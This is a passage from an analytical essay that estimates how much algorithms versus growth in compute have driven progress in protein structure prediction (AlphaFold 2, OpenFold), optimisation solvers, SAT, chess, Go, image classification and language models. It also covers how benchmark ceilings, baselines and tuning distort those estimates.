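DeepMind had replaced the 2018 design entirely. According to Jumper and colleagues, the main changes were these:

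- The network's central part, the Evoformer, works on the sequence alignment and on a table of all pairs of amino acids. Each repeatedly updates the other over 48 blocks of layers.
- The pair table is updated in triangles. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
- A final module produces the position of every amino acid directly, so training can correct the whole network according to errors in the finished structure.
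- The network feeds its own output back in and refines it, which is called recycling.
- An early version predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences, and the final version learned from these predictions as well as from measured structures.

Jumper and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of the design and measuring the change in accuracy, and concluded that many different mechanisms contributed. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who reviewed the paper before publication, wrote about the results in a post, *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021). He was surprised that removing the final module's method for reasoning in three dimensions made almost no difference as long as the network kept recycling. Accuracy fell considerably when both were removed. He also thought the network did nearly as well when only recycling was removed, but a reader replied that the published chart showed a large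 drop.

The sequence databases overlap in the same way. Jumper and colleagues reran the contest without one or both of two large collections of sequences, many of them from DNA found in soil, seawater and other environments. Leaving out one lowered the mean score by 0.4 points and leaving out the other lowered it by 0.7, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1, more than five times the sum of the separate losses. Removing one component at a time can therefore make it look unimportant when another component can replace it.

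### AlphaFold 2's compute

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. Each chip has two cores and a peak speed of about 123 trillion operations a second, so the run could have used at most 7.5 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI cautions that such estimates depend on how fully the chips were used. At 40% of peak speed, the total would be about 3 × 10²¹ operations.

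*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the compute for several sizes of that model.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | about 95 million | about 3 × 10²¹ (calculated) |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3, full size | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Training the full GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute as training AlphaFold 2, or 42 times as much if AlphaFold 2's chips ran at peak speed throughout. AlphaFold 2 still used a lot of compute for its size, because its Evoformer performs many computations with each parameter. In *ScaleFold* (2024), a project to speed up AlphaFold 2's training, the Evoformer took 72% of each step's time.

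AlQuraishi concluded that clever software had made it unnecessary for DeepMind to get past problems by brute force with its enormous computing resources, almost the opposite of what he had expected. For example, the network trained mostly on pieces of up to 256 amino acids but could predict proteins with more than 2,000. In the contest, DeepMind did run the network's central part several times per protein and combine the results. Jumper and colleagues later found that this had added little or no accuracy, and that dropping it made predictions eight times faster.

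The 11-day run accounts for only part of the compute. DeepMind trained five final models, plus an earlier one that produced the extra training examples. Six full runs would take about 1.8 × 10²² operations, still about a seventeenth of GPT-3's total. The many experiments behind the design would add more, but DeepMind doesn't report how much in its paper.

Growth in compute was still necessary. AlphaFold 2 took about 6,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet in 2012 (calculated), so a run that was modest in 2020 would have been extraordinary eight years earlier. But compute alone was not enough. Folding@home reported passing 10¹⁸ operations a second in March 2020. At that rate, it could match AlphaFold 2's main training run in about 50 minutes. The comparison is rough, since the chips that trained AlphaFold 2 perform less precise operations and Folding@home mainly studies how proteins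 move, but it shows that simulation had access to far more compute and still didn't solve the prediction problem.

### Retraining with less compute and data

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 without the code needed to train it. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the system in *OpenFold*, trained it from scratch and matched its accuracy. They measured accuracy with lDDT-Cα, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the distances between nearby amino acids in the predicted and measured structures.

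| Training time (GPU hours) | Share of the full run | Share of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3% | about 90% |
| 2,500 | 5% | about 95% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 100% |

The last twentyfold increase in training time therefore added only about 5% of the final accuracy. The score misses some benefits of the longer run, which taught the model rarer structural elements and, in its final stage, removed chemically impossible arrangements of atoms. A network designed for a small computing budget might also do better than one whose training was stopped early.

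Ahdritz and colleagues also trained the network on random samples of the known structures. With 10,000 protein chains, 7.6% of the usual set, it scored above 0.81 after 7,000 training steps, while the model trained on all the data peaked at 0.83 after 20,000. With only 1,000 chains, it reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a slightly lower median of 0.62 in the 2018 contest.

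The variety of protein chains in the training data mattered more than their number. When Ahdritz and colleagues kept only 5% of the known fold types, about 2,000 chains, the model scored 0.57 on their standard test set.

These experiments come close to half of a cross-era test, because they run the new method with fewer resources. The comparison with the first AlphaFold isn't exact, since the two systems predicted different proteins and OpenFold could use newer sequence databases. Even the model trained on 1,000 structures received alignments built from huge numbers of sequences. The missing half of the test would train the first AlphaFold with AlphaFold 2's compute to show how far the old method could have gone.

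### The regression on five systems

Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 CASP publications but could extract compute figures for only five systems, including both versions of AlphaFold. Their fitted line gives a gain of 6.7 GDT_TS points per tenfold increase in compute, with an R² of 0.87. As with chess and Go, this fit does not measure compute's share of the progress.

With five data points, even the slope is very uncertain. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 2 to 11 points per tenfold increase. Thompson and colleagues acknowledged the small sample and, in an appendix, added a second analysis that they say also strongly supports a role for compute.

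Two of the five compute figures are also doubtful. Thompson and colleagues estimated that the first AlphaFold used four times as much compute as ProSPr, an academic imitation, and they warn that this may be too low. Their highest figure, 1.22 × 10²² operations, equals 128 processors each running continuously at 100 trillion operations a second for 11 days. This suggests they counted each of AlphaFold 2's cores as roughly a whole chip. Their figure is about four times the estimate in the table above, though an error of that size matters less on a logarithmic scale.

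The bigger problem is that AlphaFold 2 had both the most compute and the newest method, so the regression can't separate their effects on its score. With so few points, one system at the end of the line also strongly influences the slope.

A rough check suggests that compute explains less than half of the jump from 2018 to 2020. Thompson and colleagues report that compute grew about fourfold a year, or 16-fold in two years. On their slope, that would add 8 points. AlphaFold 2's median of 87 on free-modelling targets was 28 points above the first AlphaFold's median, and 17 points above the higher figure of 70. The check isn't conclusive, because DeepMind's compute may have grown faster than the trend. But the slope probably overstates the effect of compute, because it includes some of the gain from AlphaFold 2's new design.

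Scores from different contests are also hard to compare. In *OpenProteinSet*, AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6 on 90 protein domains (parts that fold separately) from the 2022 contest, 13 points below its average in 2020. The targets were different, and the 2022 test used only one of the five models. A 13-point difference corresponds to a 100-fold change in compute on the regression's slope, but the network's design and training were the same in both tests.

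### Did more data cause the jump?

The number of known structures can't explain much of the progress between 2018 and 2020. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 only on measured structures released by 30 April 2018, just before that year's contest began, and other teams could have used the same structures. The network also used newer structures as templates when making predictions, but Ahdritz and colleagues report that templates have little effect unless a protein has few or no known relatives.

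Newer sequence data may have helped a little more. The larger of the two collections in the database test covers 2.2 billion proteins, but it draws partly on databases from 2017, and several other teams used it. The other collection dates from December 2018. Together they added 6.1 points, well below the 17- to 28-point rise, and much of their data already existed in 2018.

Over a longer period, data mattered a great deal. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy falls substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and that sequences beyond about 100 add little. DNA sequencing therefore greatly improved predictions for proteins whose alignments it brought above about 30 sequences, but helped little with proteins that already had many known relatives.

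Sequences are also accumulating much faster than structures. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, one large collection of protein sequences grew by 20% between 2022 and 2023, while the Protein Data Bank, the main archive of measured structures, grew by 6.5%. AlphaFold 2 could use sequences as input and could also learn from its own predictions of their structures, which partly substituted for measured ones.

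### Do protein models still gain from scale?

By the 2024 contest, CASP16, the assessors regarded predicting the fold of a single protein domain as nearly solved. The benchmark can therefore show little further progress on this task, which AlphaFold 2 made famous, and researchers have turned to harder ones, such as predicting how several molecules fit together.

AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024. It predicts complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and its overall design is similar to AlphaFold 2's, according to *A Survey on Memory-Efficient Transformer-Based Model Training in AI for Science* (2025). Open counterparts such as Chai-1 and Boltz-1 followed later that year.

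Training compute grew more slowly after AlphaFold 2 than before it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest specialised protein models, which include AlphaFold, has grown about 2.2-fold a year since May 2022. For protein language models, which learn by predicting hidden or upcoming amino acids in sequences, the rate has been about 3.7-fold a year since May 2021. These estimates are based on few models, and the interval for specialised models is 1.1-fold to 7.4-fold a year. Villalobos and Atanasov, who introduced the expanded data in 2025, describe rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 followed by a slowdown.

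Making protein language models larger has improved them. xTrimoPGLM-100B, which took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly twice as many as GPT-3, beat smaller models on most of its tests. But the gains may shrink as models grow, as *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) found when it trained models with 5 million to 650 million parameters.

Data and training methods can also matter as much as model design. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) compares a new model with a version of Meta's widely used protein language model ESM2 that was trained on about 7.5 times as much data. The paper attributes ESM2's better results at least partly to its larger training run and training recipe.

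*SimpleFold* (2025), a model from Apple, is the best evidence that scale can replace some of AlphaFold 2's specialized design. It has no triangle updates or sequence alignments, only standard transformer layers that receive information from ESM2. The largest version has 2.86 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as AlphaFold 2, but one pass takes about 1.4 trillion operations, compared with 30 trillion for AlphaFold 2. A commentary, *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, describes SimpleFold as a little less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster, and says that it improves well with size.

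SimpleFold doesn't show that scale alone could have solved the problem in 2020. The compute used for a SimpleFold prediction doesn't include the large amount used to train ESM2. SimpleFold was also trained on about 9 million structures predicted by earlier systems, so it benefited from their methods even though it left out their components.

Extra inference compute can help with difficult proteins. The review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* recommends AFSample when other approaches fail. This program runs AlphaFold many times with different settings to produce a wide range of candidate structures, which takes significantly more compute.

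Some of the remaining failures seem to come more from a shortage of suitable examples. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) discusses CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that researchers retrained without proteins' alternative shapes. CFold predicted 57% of those shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate, but it consistently failed on proteins that switch between two very different folds.

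## Can the shares reported for different domains be compared?

The shares cannot be compared as published. Estimates of algorithms' share of progress range from 5% for one pair of language models to 71% for one pair of image classifiers, but they differ in their units of performance, what they count as compute, and their baselines. The figures of 88% for chess and 87% for protein prediction are R² values rather than shares of progress.

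### Units of performance

Time to a solution converts directly into compute. A new program that halves the time on the same machine gives the same speedup as a computer twice as fast, whether the old program took an hour or a second. The scales that AI researchers use are harder to convert into compute.

Accuracy and GDT_TS can't exceed 100, so points near the top usually take more effort. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts errors by a factor of about 500, while the second cuts them by less than half.

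In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues describe this pattern with the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the model of image classification, C is a system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets the steepness. If α is 1 and capability equals difficulty, the system scores 50%, and one more unit of capability adds 23 points. If the system is already three units above the benchmark's difficulty, one more unit adds only 3 points. The real limits can also differ from 0 and 100%. Guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options, and mistakes in a benchmark can keep even a perfect system below 100%.

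Language models' prediction error cannot fall below a certain minimum, and getting slightly closer to it can take much more compute. In their study of published language models, Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer typically lowered the part of the error above that minimum by only 4.6%, and that other designs would have needed about 7.2 times as much compute for the same improvement.

They calculated their shares of 5 to 40% on another scale, perplexity, which grows exponentially with the error. Lowering the error from 4 to 3 cuts perplexity from about 55 to 20, but lowering it from 3 to 2 cuts perplexity only from 20 to 7. Elo has no fixed ceiling, but Stockfish 8 gained far fewer points from each doubling of compute as it got stronger.

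Curved scales also change the shares. Suppose algorithms supply two doublings of effective compute and physical compute supplies four, so algorithms account for a third of the doublings. On some test, the six doublings add 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points in turn. The algorithms' two doublings add 48 of the 63 points if they come first but only 3 if they come last. Their Shapley value is the average of the two, 25.5 points, or 40% of the total. If the test were so easy that either input alone could reach the top score, each input would get half the credit by Shapley value, however many doublings it supplied.

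In image classification, this effect is small. The shares barely changed when Erdil and Besiroglu used log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which give gains near the top more weight. Predicted accuracy rose from about 61% for AlexNet to 86% for ViT-H/14, a range in which the curve doesn't flatten enough to matter much. That result provides little evidence about the effect on Elo over six decades, or on protein predictions that approach the top of the GDT_TS scale.

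Even time is a poor unit when a program doesn't finish. The MILP speed-up ranged from 37-fold to 8,125-fold, depending on how Koch and colleagues counted unfinished runs. With a 20-fold gain from hardware, algorithms' share would range from 55% to 75% (calculated). The share changes much less than the speed-up because it depends on the speed-up's logarithm.

### Hardware speed or all compute

Koch and colleagues compared better algorithms with the speed-up of a desktop computer. Most studies of language models compare better algorithms with the total compute used in training, which also grows when developers buy more chips or run them for longer.

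This choice can decide whether algorithms or compute get most of the credit. Gundlach and colleagues set the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain for language models beside a rise in training compute of seven orders of magnitude. Since 22,000 is about 4.34 orders of magnitude, algorithms' share is

4.34/(4.34 + 7) = 38%.

They also compare it with Moore's law, which would have made hardware about 32 times more efficient in ten years, or 1.51 orders of magnitude. By that yardstick, the share is

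4.34/(4.34 + 1.51) = 74%.

Both shares are calculated from the published gains, and both can be useful. The 74% applies to a developer with a constant budget while chips improved at the pace of Moore's law. The 38% applies to the field's largest models, whose developers also spent far more on compute. Moore's law accounts for only 5 of the roughly 23 doublings in their training compute.

Even the gain from hardware alone depends on how researchers measure it. Koch and colleagues found a 20-fold speed-up over about 19 years, while a doubling every two years would have made it about 700-fold. Part of the gap is probably because the old programs couldn't use new processor instructions without being recompiled, or extra cores without being substantially redesigned. Using the 700-fold figure would lower algorithms' share from 42% to 25% for LP and from 57% to 37% for MILP (calculated).

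The measured speed-up also depends on what else the computer is doing. In one test by Koch and colleagues, performance halved when they kept the whole machine busy. A hardware gain of 10-fold instead of 20-fold would raise algorithms' share to 49% for LP and 63% for MILP.

A longer record for MILP has the same problem. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a paper on statistical methods, cites a software speed-up of 780,000-fold from 1991 to 2015 and a hardware speed-up of about 570,000-fold from 1993 to 2015. These figures would put algorithms' share at 51%. But the hardware estimate seems far too high for a single processor, so it probably refers to much larger machines. Hernandez and Brown put the gain from Moore's law at about 1,500-fold over a 21-year record of MILP progress. Using that figure instead would raise the share to about 65%, although the periods don't match exactly.

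Some comparisons use money instead of operations. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in the DawnBench contest cut the dollar cost of matching ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by a factor of 184 from the contest's starting point. The number of operations fell only tenfold over four years. The cost also reflects faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip, so the 184-fold saving doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone.

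### Old and new baselines

Suppose compute grows 16-fold while researchers develop a new method. The new method can match the old method's best result with a quarter of the compute, but the old method would need 64 times as much compute as the new one to match the new method's best result. Compute contributes four doublings. Algorithms contribute two doublings if the old result is the baseline, which makes their share of progress 33%, or six if the new result is the baseline, which makes it 60%.

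The 33% describes progress on work that people could already do, while the 60% also reflects work that the new method made practical. The published studies use both kinds of baseline. The 44-fold gain in image classification is measured at AlexNet's level of performance, and the 50-fold gain for MILP covers only problems that old solvers could finish. The 3,360-fold gain for language models applies at the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023. If it were replaced with the gain of about 20-fold estimated for runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms' share would drop from 70% to 46%, measured against Moore's law (calculated).

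Koch and colleagues describe how the balance between algorithms and hardware changes as a problem gets easier to solve. When a problem first becomes solvable, the reason is nearly always better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both make it faster to solve. Once it is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware. Studies of easy problems will therefore tend to find a larger share for hardware than studies of newly solvable ones.

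Measured progress can depend heavily on the starting date, as it does for a very large linear program called zib03. No solver could handle it when it became public in January 2008. In 2009, the solver CPLEX solved it in 139 days. Newer software on a machine with 88 processor cores later took 16.5 hours, which is about 200 times faster. Koch and colleagues call the progress in the first year "infinite" because there was no earlier solving time for comparison.

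Using AlexNet as the baseline creates a similar problem, because the study measures only the efficiency gains that came after it. Hernandez and Brown argue that the first system to reach a new capability may already be at least 100 times as efficient as earlier methods. Combining a 100-fold gain with the measured 44-fold gain would raise algorithms' share from 61% to 78%, using Moore's law for comparison (calculated). The 100-fold figure is a rough guess, and nobody has tested it by scaling up the systems that came before AlexNet.

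### Shares of effective compute

Doublings of effective compute are a common unit for domains where researchers have estimated both the algorithmic gain and the growth in compute. Each algorithmic share in the table is the logarithm of the algorithmic gain divided by the sum of the logarithms of the algorithmic gain and the growth in compute. The last three rows need further assumptions.

| Domain and period | Gain from algorithms | Growth in compute | Algorithms' share |
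|---|---|---|---|
| LP, 2001 to 2020 | 9× | 20× | 42% |
| MILP, 2001 to 2020 | 50× | 20× | 57% |
| Image classification, AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | about 1,600× | about 8,500× | 45% |
| Language models to 2023, trend in published results | 22,000× | 10 million× | 38% |
| Language models to 2023, later experiments | 3,360× | 10 million× | 33.5% |
| Chess, 1957 to 2019 | if each doubling of compute adds the same Elo | about 1.4× a year | 13 to 26% |
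| Go, from 1990 | if the regression slope is due to compute alone | about 2× a year | about 15% |
| Protein prediction, 2018 to 2020 | if each doubling of compute adds the same GDT_TS | about 16× | 53 to 71% |

The chess range comes from the two rules of thumb for how much Elo a faster computer adds, under which hardware accounts for 74 to 87% of the yearly Elo gain. A share of the Elo gain would also be a share of the doublings if every doubling of compute added the same Elo, but Stockfish 8's results contradict that assumption. Hippke's comparison of two Stockfish versions doesn't need the assumption, because it measures how much more compute the older version needed to match the newer one. It attributes about 62% of the doublings from 2013 to 2021 to software.

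For Go, the conversion also assumes that Elo rises evenly with compute. The 15% figure is likely too low because the regression's slope probably includes some algorithmic progress.

The Go figure also leaves out most of the compute used to train neural networks. Hernandez and Brown found that AlphaZero, a later program from AlphaGo's laboratory, needed one-eighth as much training compute as its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, to reach the same strength. They caution that this result reflects about a year's work by one research group, so it isn't comparable with the progress of a whole field.

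The protein estimate comes from the earlier rough check, in which compute added about 8 of the 17 to 28 points gained between the two AlphaFold systems. If points get harder to gain near the top of the scale, compute would have added fewer than 8, and algorithms' share would be higher.

The SAT contest isn't in the table because its results are counts of solved problems. Converting them would require knowing how many more problems each solver could finish with each doubling of computer speed.

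Across the four domains that need no conversion from Elo or GDT_TS, algorithms' share ranges from about a third to 57%, a much narrower range than the published 5 to 71%. The remaining differences are within the uncertainty of the estimates. For image classification, the slow and fast ends of the estimated rate of algorithmic progress give a share of 23 to 65%. The same calculation gives 25 to 51% for the trend in published language model results.

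The language-model share also depends on which improvements count as algorithmic. The table excludes most progress in post-training, the training that follows the main stage of learning from text. Anson Ho's best guess, in his essay for Epoch AI, is that compute efficiency improves tenfold a year when gains from better data and post-training are included, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, algorithms would account for 62% of progress, with a range of 33% to 73% (calculated).

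But the table still doesn't measure compute the same way in every row. The figures for LP and MILP include only the increase in desktop computer speed, while those for image classification and language models also include bigger budgets. There is no comparable estimate of how much more computing power people now use to solve LP and MILP problems. If they use bigger machines or longer runs than they did in 2001, algorithms' share of the total is lower than the table shows.

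Using Moore's law for every domain removes the effect of budgets, but the shares then spread out again:

- 25% for LP
- 37% for MILP
- 73% for image classification
- 70 to 74% for language models

Solvers and neural networks differ mostly in how fast they have improved. Koch and colleagues found that algorithms made MILP solving about 22% faster each year. For language models, Ho and colleagues' estimated halving time implies that the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The shares in the table look similar because compute for neural networks also grew much faster.

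Comparing rates instead of shares avoids the problem of budgets. Ho and colleagues report that algorithmic progress in many fields has been equivalent to doubling compute every one to two years. But rates still depend on the unit and the baseline. For example, Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dorner, which found that efficiency in learning video games and simulated physical tasks doubled every 5 to 18 months. Dorner measured efficiency by how much practice a system needed, so a method that halved the practice but doubled the computation per step would look twice as efficient without saving any compute.

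## Do the age and selection of benchmarks change the measured share?

The age and selection of benchmarks can change the measured share a great deal. In image classification, algorithms' share of progress ranges from about half to more than 90% by one calculation, depending only on how accurate the networks have to be. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between systems as scores approach the maximum, and developers tune their programs to the benchmarks. Researchers tend to study fields that have a good benchmark and a record of improvement.

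### Easy and hard thresholds

The share of progress attributed to algorithms depends on how hard the chosen threshold is for the old method to reach. The share is small if growth in compute would soon have enabled the old method to reach the threshold anyway, and almost the whole if the old method could hardly reach it.

Erdil and Besiroglu used their equation for image classification to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given top-1 accuracy halved. The last column gives algorithms' share of the doublings in effective compute, assuming compute doubled every 7.4 months, its average pace between AlexNet and ViT-H/14.

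| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 49% |
| 70% | 7.46 | 50% |
| 80% | 6.71 | 52% |
| 84% | 5.35 | 58% |
| 88% | 0.67 | 92% |

The jump in the last row occurs because the equation limits accuracy for a given amount of training data. With AlexNet's data, the limit rises slowly as algorithms make better use of data, from 86% in 2012 to 87% in 2017 and 88% in 2023 (calculated). A network close to the limit needs an enormous amount of compute to gain another percentage point, so even a tiny rise in the limit greatly reduces the compute needed.

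With AlexNet's data and the methods of 2017, the equation gives the first four halving times in the table to within 0.1 months. If algorithms had not become better at using data, the halving time would be 8.1 months at every threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu couldn't distinguish the improvement in data use from zero, so the tenfold difference between easy and hard thresholds is a prediction that nobody has measured.

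The limit may also be too low. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation puts the 2021 limit at 87.6%, even with unlimited compute, but they mention a network from that year that reached about 87% without extra training data. They warn against using the equation far outside the range of their data.

Hernandez and Brown worried that the pace would depend heavily on the level of accuracy, and were surprised to find almost the same halving time at AlexNet's level as at ResNet-50's. Their result fits the upper rows of the table, where a 20-point difference in accuracy changes the halving time by only a month, but it doesn't cover the highest accuracy levels.

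The evidence from optimisation software is more direct. Koch and colleagues summarise several studies that compared old and new versions of CPLEX and reported separate results for large or difficult problems. The shares in brackets are calculated by assuming that hardware doubles in speed every two years, in line with Moore's law.

| Comparison | Average speed-up | Speed-up on large or difficult problems |
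|---|---|---|
| LP, 1997 to 2001 | 2.3× (38%) | over 20× (at least 68%) |
| MILP, 1997 to 2002 | about 12× (59%) | 528× (78%) |
| MILP, 2002 to 2012 | 4.7× (31%) | up to 79× (56%) |

The 528-fold speed-up is for problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Picking problems this way probably exaggerates the gain, because solving times depend partly on luck. Reordering a problem's variables and constraints doesn't change the mathematics, but it can make a solver much faster or slower. Some of these problems may have taken the old version so long only because of bad luck, and a new version would then look faster on them even without better methods.

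Luck can also lead to underestimates of progress. Grace gave each SAT problem equal weight by dividing its later solving time by its earlier one. This gives too much weight to problems that a solver happened to solve unusually quickly the first time, so she expects her yearly rates to be too low.

No threshold can capture the gain from making something possible for the first time. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play video games, to AlphaGo's strength at Go could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo. They think such multiples can become too large to mean much, and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

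### Benchmarks near their ceiling

Near a benchmark's ceiling, small differences in score correspond to large differences in compute. By Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, raising ImageNet accuracy by one point takes 1.4 times as much compute at 60% accuracy, 3.1 times as much at 80% and 21 times as much at 84% (calculated with AlexNet's data and the methods of 2017).

Wrong labels in the test matter much more at higher accuracy. A one-percentage-point error hardly affects a comparison at 60% accuracy, but at 84% it could change the estimated compute-equivalent gain about twentyfold.

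In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimate capabilities on a scale where zero is set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 (2023) is at 1.60 and GPT-5 (2025) is at 2.65. The table shows the scores their equation predicts on WinoGrande and on a hypothetical benchmark two units harder but otherwise the same.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain (points) |
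|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 83% | 93% | 10 |
| Two units harder | 40% | 66% | 26 |

The model improves by the same amount in both rows. On WinoGrande, o1 and o3, two OpenAI models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, would score less than two points apart.

Draws have a similar effect in chess. The last doubling of compute in Hippke's test of Stockfish 8 added 14 Elo, which corresponds to an expected score of 52%. An engine could get that score by winning 4 games out of 100 and drawing the rest. If strong engines draw nearly every game, neither a faster computer nor a better program can add much Elo.

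Saturation therefore doesn't favour compute or algorithms in itself, but it makes any conversion from points to compute less reliable.

Tests that measure time can also run into a limit. Koch and colleagues could time solvers only to the nearest second. Some problems that took the old solvers up to 6,000 seconds took the new ones a second or less, so the true speed-up may be larger than the recorded one. Koch and colleagues also left out 19 problems that had become too quick to compare. Both generations of solvers ran on the same hardware, so the limit leads to an underestimate of algorithmic progress.

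AI systems match human performance sooner on newer benchmarks. Hernandez and Brown report that this took 15 years on MNIST, 7 years on ImageNet, and 9 months on GLUE, a set of language tests. Ho and colleagues say most recent benchmarks saturate within one to two years, which is too short to measure a long-run trend with any one of them.

### Tuning to the benchmark

A developer can also raise a score by adapting a program to the test. Because this takes no extra compute, it counts as algorithmic progress even if the program does no better on other problems.

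According to *Operational Research*, researchers now routinely test all new MILP methods on MIPLIB. Koch and colleagues say developers tuned their solvers heavily on its 2010 and 2017 editions, which favours the newer solvers and may exaggerate progress. Koch and colleagues also ran every solver with its default settings. Adjusting the settings by hand might have helped the old solvers more, although the new ones have more settings to adjust.

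Grace looked for signs of tuning in the SAT competitions. The organisers publish the problems and reuse some in later years, so programmers could prepare for them. The random problems are new each time, so progress on them should be slower if tuning mattered a lot.

Solving times for random problems fell by 12% a year at the 25th percentile and 29% a year at the 75th, compared with 19% for industrial and handcrafted problems. Grace concludes that tuning probably had little effect. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since random problems showed faster progress at only one of the two percentiles. The random problems also come from the same distributions in each competition, so programmers could tune their solvers to the type of problem.

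Language models also show signs of specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than its general capability would predict. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills.

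Better coding is useful in its own right, so specialising in it isn't the same as gaming a test. But an estimate based only on coding benchmarks would attribute more algorithmic progress to Anthropic than one based only on image benchmarks.

### Which fields and problems get studied

Grace warns that many of her estimates are "optimistic rather than representative". People notice problems on which progress is fast, and some reports use such problems to argue for funding. Qualities that are easy to measure may also improve faster than others, especially if developers use the measurements to guide their work. She therefore trusts competitions more than reviews that choose their examples in hindsight.

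SAT shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. João Marques-Silva collected solving times for problems he chose to illustrate rapid progress. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a 180,000-fold speed-up, although it is unclear what hardware he used. At the competitions' rate of 19% less time a year, seven years would give only about a 4.4-fold speed-up. The periods differ, and Marques-Silva's includes the start of modern clause-learning solvers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even his collection includes a problem that none of its solvers could finish.

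Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had received heavy investment and on which people agreed progress had been large. They suspect similar tasks would show similar gains, but think the same techniques might help much less with some kinds of reasoning. About half of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied hardly improved, so algorithms' share of progress across all of computing is probably lower than studies of successful fields suggest. But a field can also attract attention because more compute transformed it, and studying such fields would overstate compute's share.

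Selection within a study can have the opposite effect. The 50-fold MILP speed-up leaves out the 149 problems in MIPLIB 2017 that the old solvers couldn't finish within 24 hours. On those, the new solvers were at least 830 times faster on average.

Adding these problems to the 105 that both generations could finish would raise the average speed-up from 50-fold to at least 260-fold. Given the measured 20-fold hardware gain, algorithms' share would rise from 57% to at least 65%. Koch and colleagues consider the 830-fold figure misleading because it depends on the time limit, but counting only the 105 leaves out the problems on which better algorithms mattered most.

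Koch and colleagues also excluded 12 problems that the new solvers couldn't finish within six hours. Neither generation of solvers is much use on those problems, so excluding them makes progress look more general than it was.

### Does maturity explain the order of the domains?

Across these domains, older fields don't consistently depend more on compute, as they should if the best ideas come early. Chess seems to fit that pattern, since its programs date back to the 1950s and algorithms account for only about 13 to 26% of the doublings since then. But the algorithmic share is 57% for MILP, which also has a long history, and 34 to 38% for language models from 2012 to 2023, even though the transformer dates only from 2017.

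Grace found that solving times fell faster for harder SAT problems, which suggests that progress on a single problem slows as the problem ages and becomes easier to solve. But a field can keep adding new problems. MIPLIB had new editions in 2010 and 2017, so MILP researchers always have problems that are hard for current solvers, while the main ImageNet test has stayed the same.

Some evidence suggests that MILP solvers are improving more slowly. The earlier CPLEX studies imply a gain of about 64% a year from 1997 to 2002 and 17% a year from 2002 to 2012 (calculated). The 17% figure is probably too low, because the old version ran out of time on 732 of the 2,928 problems and the new one on only 87. Koch and colleagues' estimate of 22% a year for roughly 2001 to 2020 also suggests progress continued.

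A recent release shows a smaller gain. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) compares the new version of SCIP, a freely available solver, with the previous major version on identical machines. The new version was about 2% faster on MILP problems overall and 8% faster on those that took at least 100 seconds. The test used only problems that earlier releases could solve, so it would miss any that had just become solvable. The developers also worked on goals other than speed, such as a new mode that avoids rounding errors.

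In the SAT contest by Fichte and colleagues, solvers improved greatly between 2003 and 2016 but not after that. Glucose, from 2016, solved more problems than either of the 2019 solvers on both the old machine and the new one. Three years and 200 problems are too few to show that progress had stopped, and Glucose solved 188 of the 200 on the new machine, which left little room for improvement.

Even if algorithms improve more slowly in a mature field, their share of progress can still rise if hardware gains slow down more. Koch and colleagues think this was happening in LP and MILP by 2020. Each new idea helped with fewer problems, but solvers still improved significantly with every release, while gains from faster hardware had mostly stalled. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes some of the continuing progress to more effective use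 of graphics processors for linear programs, so hardware may have started to contribute more again since then.

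## Do algorithms get more credit where compute was scarce?

When compute grows slowly, algorithms account for a larger share of progress even if they improve no faster. Scarce compute might also push people to invent better methods, but there is little evidence that it has. Algorithms have improved fastest for neural networks, where compute has also grown fastest.

### What the arithmetic predicts

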